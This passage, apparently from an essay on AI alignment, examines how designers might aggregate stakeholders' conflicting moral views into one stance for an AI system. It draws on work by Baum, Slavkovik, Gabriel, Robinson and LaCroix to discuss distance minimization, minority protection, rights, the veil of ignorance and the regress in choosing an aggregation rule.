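3. Concessions by different people are comparable, so the designer can add them up.
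4. The stance with the smallest total concession is the fairest.

A polarized population is a hard case for the second premise. Suppose 50 people think privacy should have an importance of 0 and 50 think it should have an importance of 1. The mean is 0.5, which nobody holds. Whether it asks for the least total concession depends on how the burden grows with the gap:

| Burden on each person | Total at 0 | Total at 0.5 | Total at 1 |
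|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the gap | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Equal to the squared gap | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 1 for any gap at all | 50 | 100 | 50 |

The mean is the best compromise only in the second row. The third row describes people who think a partial violation of a principle is as bad as a complete one. For them, splitting the difference doubles the total concession. *The Problem (and the Value) of Radical Moral Disagreement* (Lyreskog, Wilkinson and Atuire, 2025) lists growing polarization and emotional intensity that precludes compromise as features of radical moral disagreements. Baum gives the example of one person who thinks excessive pollution should be banned whatever the benefit, and another who thinks people must always be free to drive as they like. A designer can limit how strongly each view counts, but this distorts both views.

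A permanent minority is a problem for the third and fourth premises. Suppose 100 people answer ten unrelated yes/no questions and split 60 to 40 on each. The nearest stance follows the majority every time. The losses could be spread evenly, so that everyone loses four questions, or the same 40 people could lose all ten. The total Hamming distance is 400 either way, so minimizing it gives the designer no reason to prefer the first case. But in the second case, the 40 don't have the usual consolation for losing a vote, which is that they may win the next one.

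### Protecting people who keep losing

One remedy is a different norm. The designer can count how many questions each person loses and square that number before adding. If the minority decides *k* of the ten questions, the total becomes

60*k*² + 40(10 − *k*)²,

which is smallest at *k* = 4. The minority gets exactly its proportional share. Minimizing the largest loss would give it five questions, but it would also give five to a single person who disagreed with 99 others about everything. Squaring avoids that, because one person in a hundred is entitled to only a tenth of a question. However, the formula doesn't show which four questions the minority should decide. If one concerns its freedom of worship and another the colour of a logo, counting them equally could leave it with the wrong four.

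Guaranteed rights deal with that problem directly. Gabriel describes rights as claims by individuals that no quantity of other people's preferences can outweigh. A designer could remove every stance that violates a right and then search for the nearest remaining stance. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, recommend taking seriously a similar condition, which the economist Amartya Sen called liberalism. It leaves some decisions to particular individuals whatever everyone else wants.

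Sen showed that guaranteeing individuals control over some decisions can conflict with what everyone prefers. In his example, a prude would like nobody to read a certain novel, but would rather read it than let a more impressionable person read it. The other person would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it than leave it unread. If each decides about their own reading, only the other person reads the novel, though both would have preferred that only the prude read it. If a designer reserves decisions for individuals, the outcome will therefore sometimes be further from everyone's wishes than another available outcome.

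When a decision affects only one user, the designer may not need a common stance. Baum and Slavkovik mention a phone that blocks images of nudity because its owner considers nudity wrong. Combining many people's views would override the owner's autonomy for no good reason. Making a separate agreement for each group of people with similar views extends the same idea.

### Decisions that come before the search

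Seth Baum argues that designers who turn to social choice to avoid imposing their own ethics still impose them, because they must settle standing, measurement and aggregation before any vote. All three appear in the quantity that a distance method minimizes, Σ *d*(*v*, *v*ᵢ). The people *i* in the sum are those with standing, the recorded views *v*ᵢ are the results of measurement, and the distance *d* and the addition are the aggregation. Designers must set all three before the search for a minimum can begin, so the search can't supply them. Baum compares this to the extension of voting rights. In the United States and elsewhere, women first got the vote because men voted to give it to them.

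The choices are often difficult:

- *Standing.* About a quarter of living people are under 15. Future generations could greatly outnumber everyone alive, but no survey can reach them, so a designer who includes them must also appoint someone to speak for them.
- *Measurement.* Baum cites a review of 41 studies that measured how much people discount future gains and losses compared with present ones. The annual rates ranged from −6%, which makes the future more important than the present, to infinity, which makes it worthless. Much of the variation seems to come from the method of measurement. Someone who supports environmental protection but drives fast has one view according to a questionnaire and another according to their car.
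- *Aggregation.* Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from each message it received, so people who wrote to it often had more influence. A vocal minority taught it to be obscene. Counting each person once might have prevented that, but it also exposes minorities to the majority's will.

Baum concludes that a designer who hoped to avoid ethical decisions has failed completely. The idea that people should have a say in what affects them still has some force, though less, because social choice reduces how much designers impose their own views. That seems right, and it means stakeholders' authority over the result is only as strong as the designer's reasons for the earlier design choices.

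Baum and Slavkovik extend this argument to the reasoning behind each decision. They distinguish three stages, in which a system evaluates the morally relevant features of its options, judges which options are permissible, and picks one of those. Their example is a content moderation system deciding whether to remove the photograph known as "Napalm Girl", which shows a naked child fleeing an attack in the Vietnam War. Removing it respects a norm that protects children but suppresses a historical document. Leaving it up violates that norm but preserves the document and keeps a public-domain image available. If the system counts favourable features, leaving the photograph up has two and removing it has one. If the system permits only options with no unfavourable feature, neither option is permissible.

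If a company asks the public whether to remove the photograph, the respondents do this weighing instead, each in their own way, and the company sees only their verdicts. If it asks about the separate features, it must choose the features and a rule for combining them. Baum and Slavkovik conclude that social aggregation moves the moral choices to a place where they are often harder to see. They don't reject aggregation, but they want designers to state their assumptions and let people challenge and revise them.

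Baum and Slavkovik present this as a disagreement with Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, who argued in a 2024 position paper that social choice should guide AI alignment when human feedback is diverse. According to Baum and Slavkovik, that paper emphasizes properties such as resistance to strategic voting and to near-copies of an option. A strong reason to agree with Conitzer and colleagues is that AI developers already combine people's judgments, as with the Borda rule in standard training, whether or not they think of it as voting. Moving the moral choice from the answer to the rule can also be an improvement, because a designer who picks a rule for its general properties, before seeing anyone's views, has less opportunity to favour a particular answer than one who picks the answer.

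The two positions are therefore closer than they first appear. They differ more clearly over anonymity, the principle that it shouldn't matter who holds which view. Baum and Slavkovik doubt that anonymity always suits moral decisions, because a person's experience or role can give them a special claim. For instance, a doctor might deserve a veto over a system that decides which patients to treat first.

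Gabriel instead bases authority on principles that people can regard as fair while they continue to disagree about morality. Even a designer who knew the true moral theory couldn't convince everyone of it by evidence and argument, and imposing it would be a form of domination. Gabriel considers three ways to find fair principles. One is to look for principles, such as human rights, that people already accept for different reasons. Another is to ask what people would choose behind a *veil of ignorance*, without knowing their own moral beliefs or place in society. The third is to add up individual views or let people vote.

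Behind a veil of ignorance, someone facing the ten questions that split 60 to 40 doesn't know which group they belong to. They expect to lose 4 questions on average if the majority decides all ten, and 4.8 if the minority decides four. Someone who wants the lowest average would let the majority decide all ten, which also gives the smallest total distance. Someone who fears the worst outcome would let the minority decide four, because that reduces the largest possible loss from ten questions to six. Gabriel thinks people behind the veil would probably oppose large gaps between those who benefit from AI and those who lose out, which favours letting the minority decide some questions. Robinson warns, however, that people can disagree about what it is rational to choose behind the veil, and about how much a hypothetical choice matters.

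Gabriel notes that voting can show that people have actually endorsed a principle, which may be necessary for AI systems that make decisions at a national or international scale. A calculated compromise doesn't show this. Visitors to the Moral Machine website answered dilemmas, but they never agreed that an average of their answers should control cars. A company could ask stakeholders to approve the nearest stance before using it, and their approval would give the stance more authority than being nearest does.

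### When distance is the right kind of answer

Robinson separates three kinds of response to disagreement:

- An *epistemic* solution treats people's views as evidence. If two friends disagree about whether a cinema is open, an adviser can use both opinions to estimate the chance that it is.
- A *compromise* solution uses people's views to find a fair or acceptable outcome. If one friend wants to ski on holiday and the other wants to snorkel, neither is mistaken.
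- A *moral* solution applies a moral theory or principle, and may ignore who believes what.

Distance minimization can be either of the first two kinds of solution. Since the Kemeny ranking is the same in both cases, a designer may not notice that they haven't chosen between them. The difference appears when new evidence arrives. For example, an adviser who learns that the cinema is closed has no reason to give weight to the friend who thinks it is open.

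The alert example mixes a largely factual question, whether the user is at risk, with a moral one, whether that risk justifies breaking confidence. Of the 101 stakeholders, 60 opposed an alert, but 27 of those did so only because they thought the user was safe. If those 27 accept good evidence that the user is at risk, the vote becomes 68 to 33 in favour of an alert. If the evidence shows that the user is safe, all 101 should oppose one. Hamming distance gives the same weight to a factual mistake as to a moral disagreement. A designer would do better to settle the facts first and look for the nearest stance only on the disagreements that remain.

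For the moral part, Robinson finds no general reason to prefer an epistemic solution to a compromise. Compromise isn't safer just because it doesn't assume that moral facts exist. If designers may never assume anything that people dispute, they can't assume that compromise is the right method either. Robinson also says that a choice could be more or less rational even if there were no moral facts, in reply to those who might argue for assuming such facts because nothing would matter otherwise.

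Robinson therefore proposes choosing between methods by *moral risk*, which combines the chance of a moral mistake with how bad it would be. The risk depends heavily on the quality of the information a method uses. A compromise on health care that uses people's shopping records may be riskier than an epistemic method that uses the considered views of moral philosophers, but with better data the compromise could be less risky. By this test, distance minimization is a reasonable way to choose a chatbot's tone, where people mainly have different tastes and a bad compromise does little harm, but a much weaker basis for deciding whose life a car should save.

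### Letting stakeholders choose the distance

If the distance is a moral choice, a designer might ask the stakeholders to make it, but their vote can fail to settle the matter. When the nineteen stakeholders ranked A, B and C, plurality picked A, Borda picked B and Kemeny picked C. Suppose everyone knows this and ranks the three rules in the same order as their winners. The rankings of the rules then match the rankings of the options, so a plurality vote would choose plurality, a Borda vote would choose Borda and a Kemeny vote would choose Kemeny.

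Asking people about the rules before anyone knows which stances would win may help, since they could then judge the rules on general grounds. But they might still disagree, and the designer would then need a rule for combining their views about rules. Gabriel notes that choosing a voting process could lead to a regress of this kind. In *The AI-design regress*, Robinson (2025) argues that disagreement about methods starts a regress like the one philosophers face when they are uncertain how to act under moral uncertainty. Robinson considers the existing strategies for stopping it either too arbitrary or too difficult to implement, and argues that AI designers need a new one.

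The regress doesn't always matter. If more than half of the stakeholders hold the same complete stance, that stance is the nearest under every summed distance, so they don't need to agree on a distance. A designer can also try several defensible distances and see whether the result changes. If it does, as with the nineteen stakeholders, the designer has to end the regress by choosing a distance and defending it. Moral risk can guide that choice, but people will disagree about the risks too. Someone who is nearly certain of one moral theory will see little risk in building it into an AI, and may think that hedging between theories is riskier.

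The choice of distance doesn't have to be permanent, though. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) argues that alignment is a continuing problem of governance, in which institutions decide what counts as aligned enough, for whom, and what may be given up for it. Its example of a failure is predictive policing, where the communities most affected have the least opportunity to correct the system. People who keep losing have some reason to accept a stance far from their own if a company lets them challenge its choice of distance and commits to answering them.
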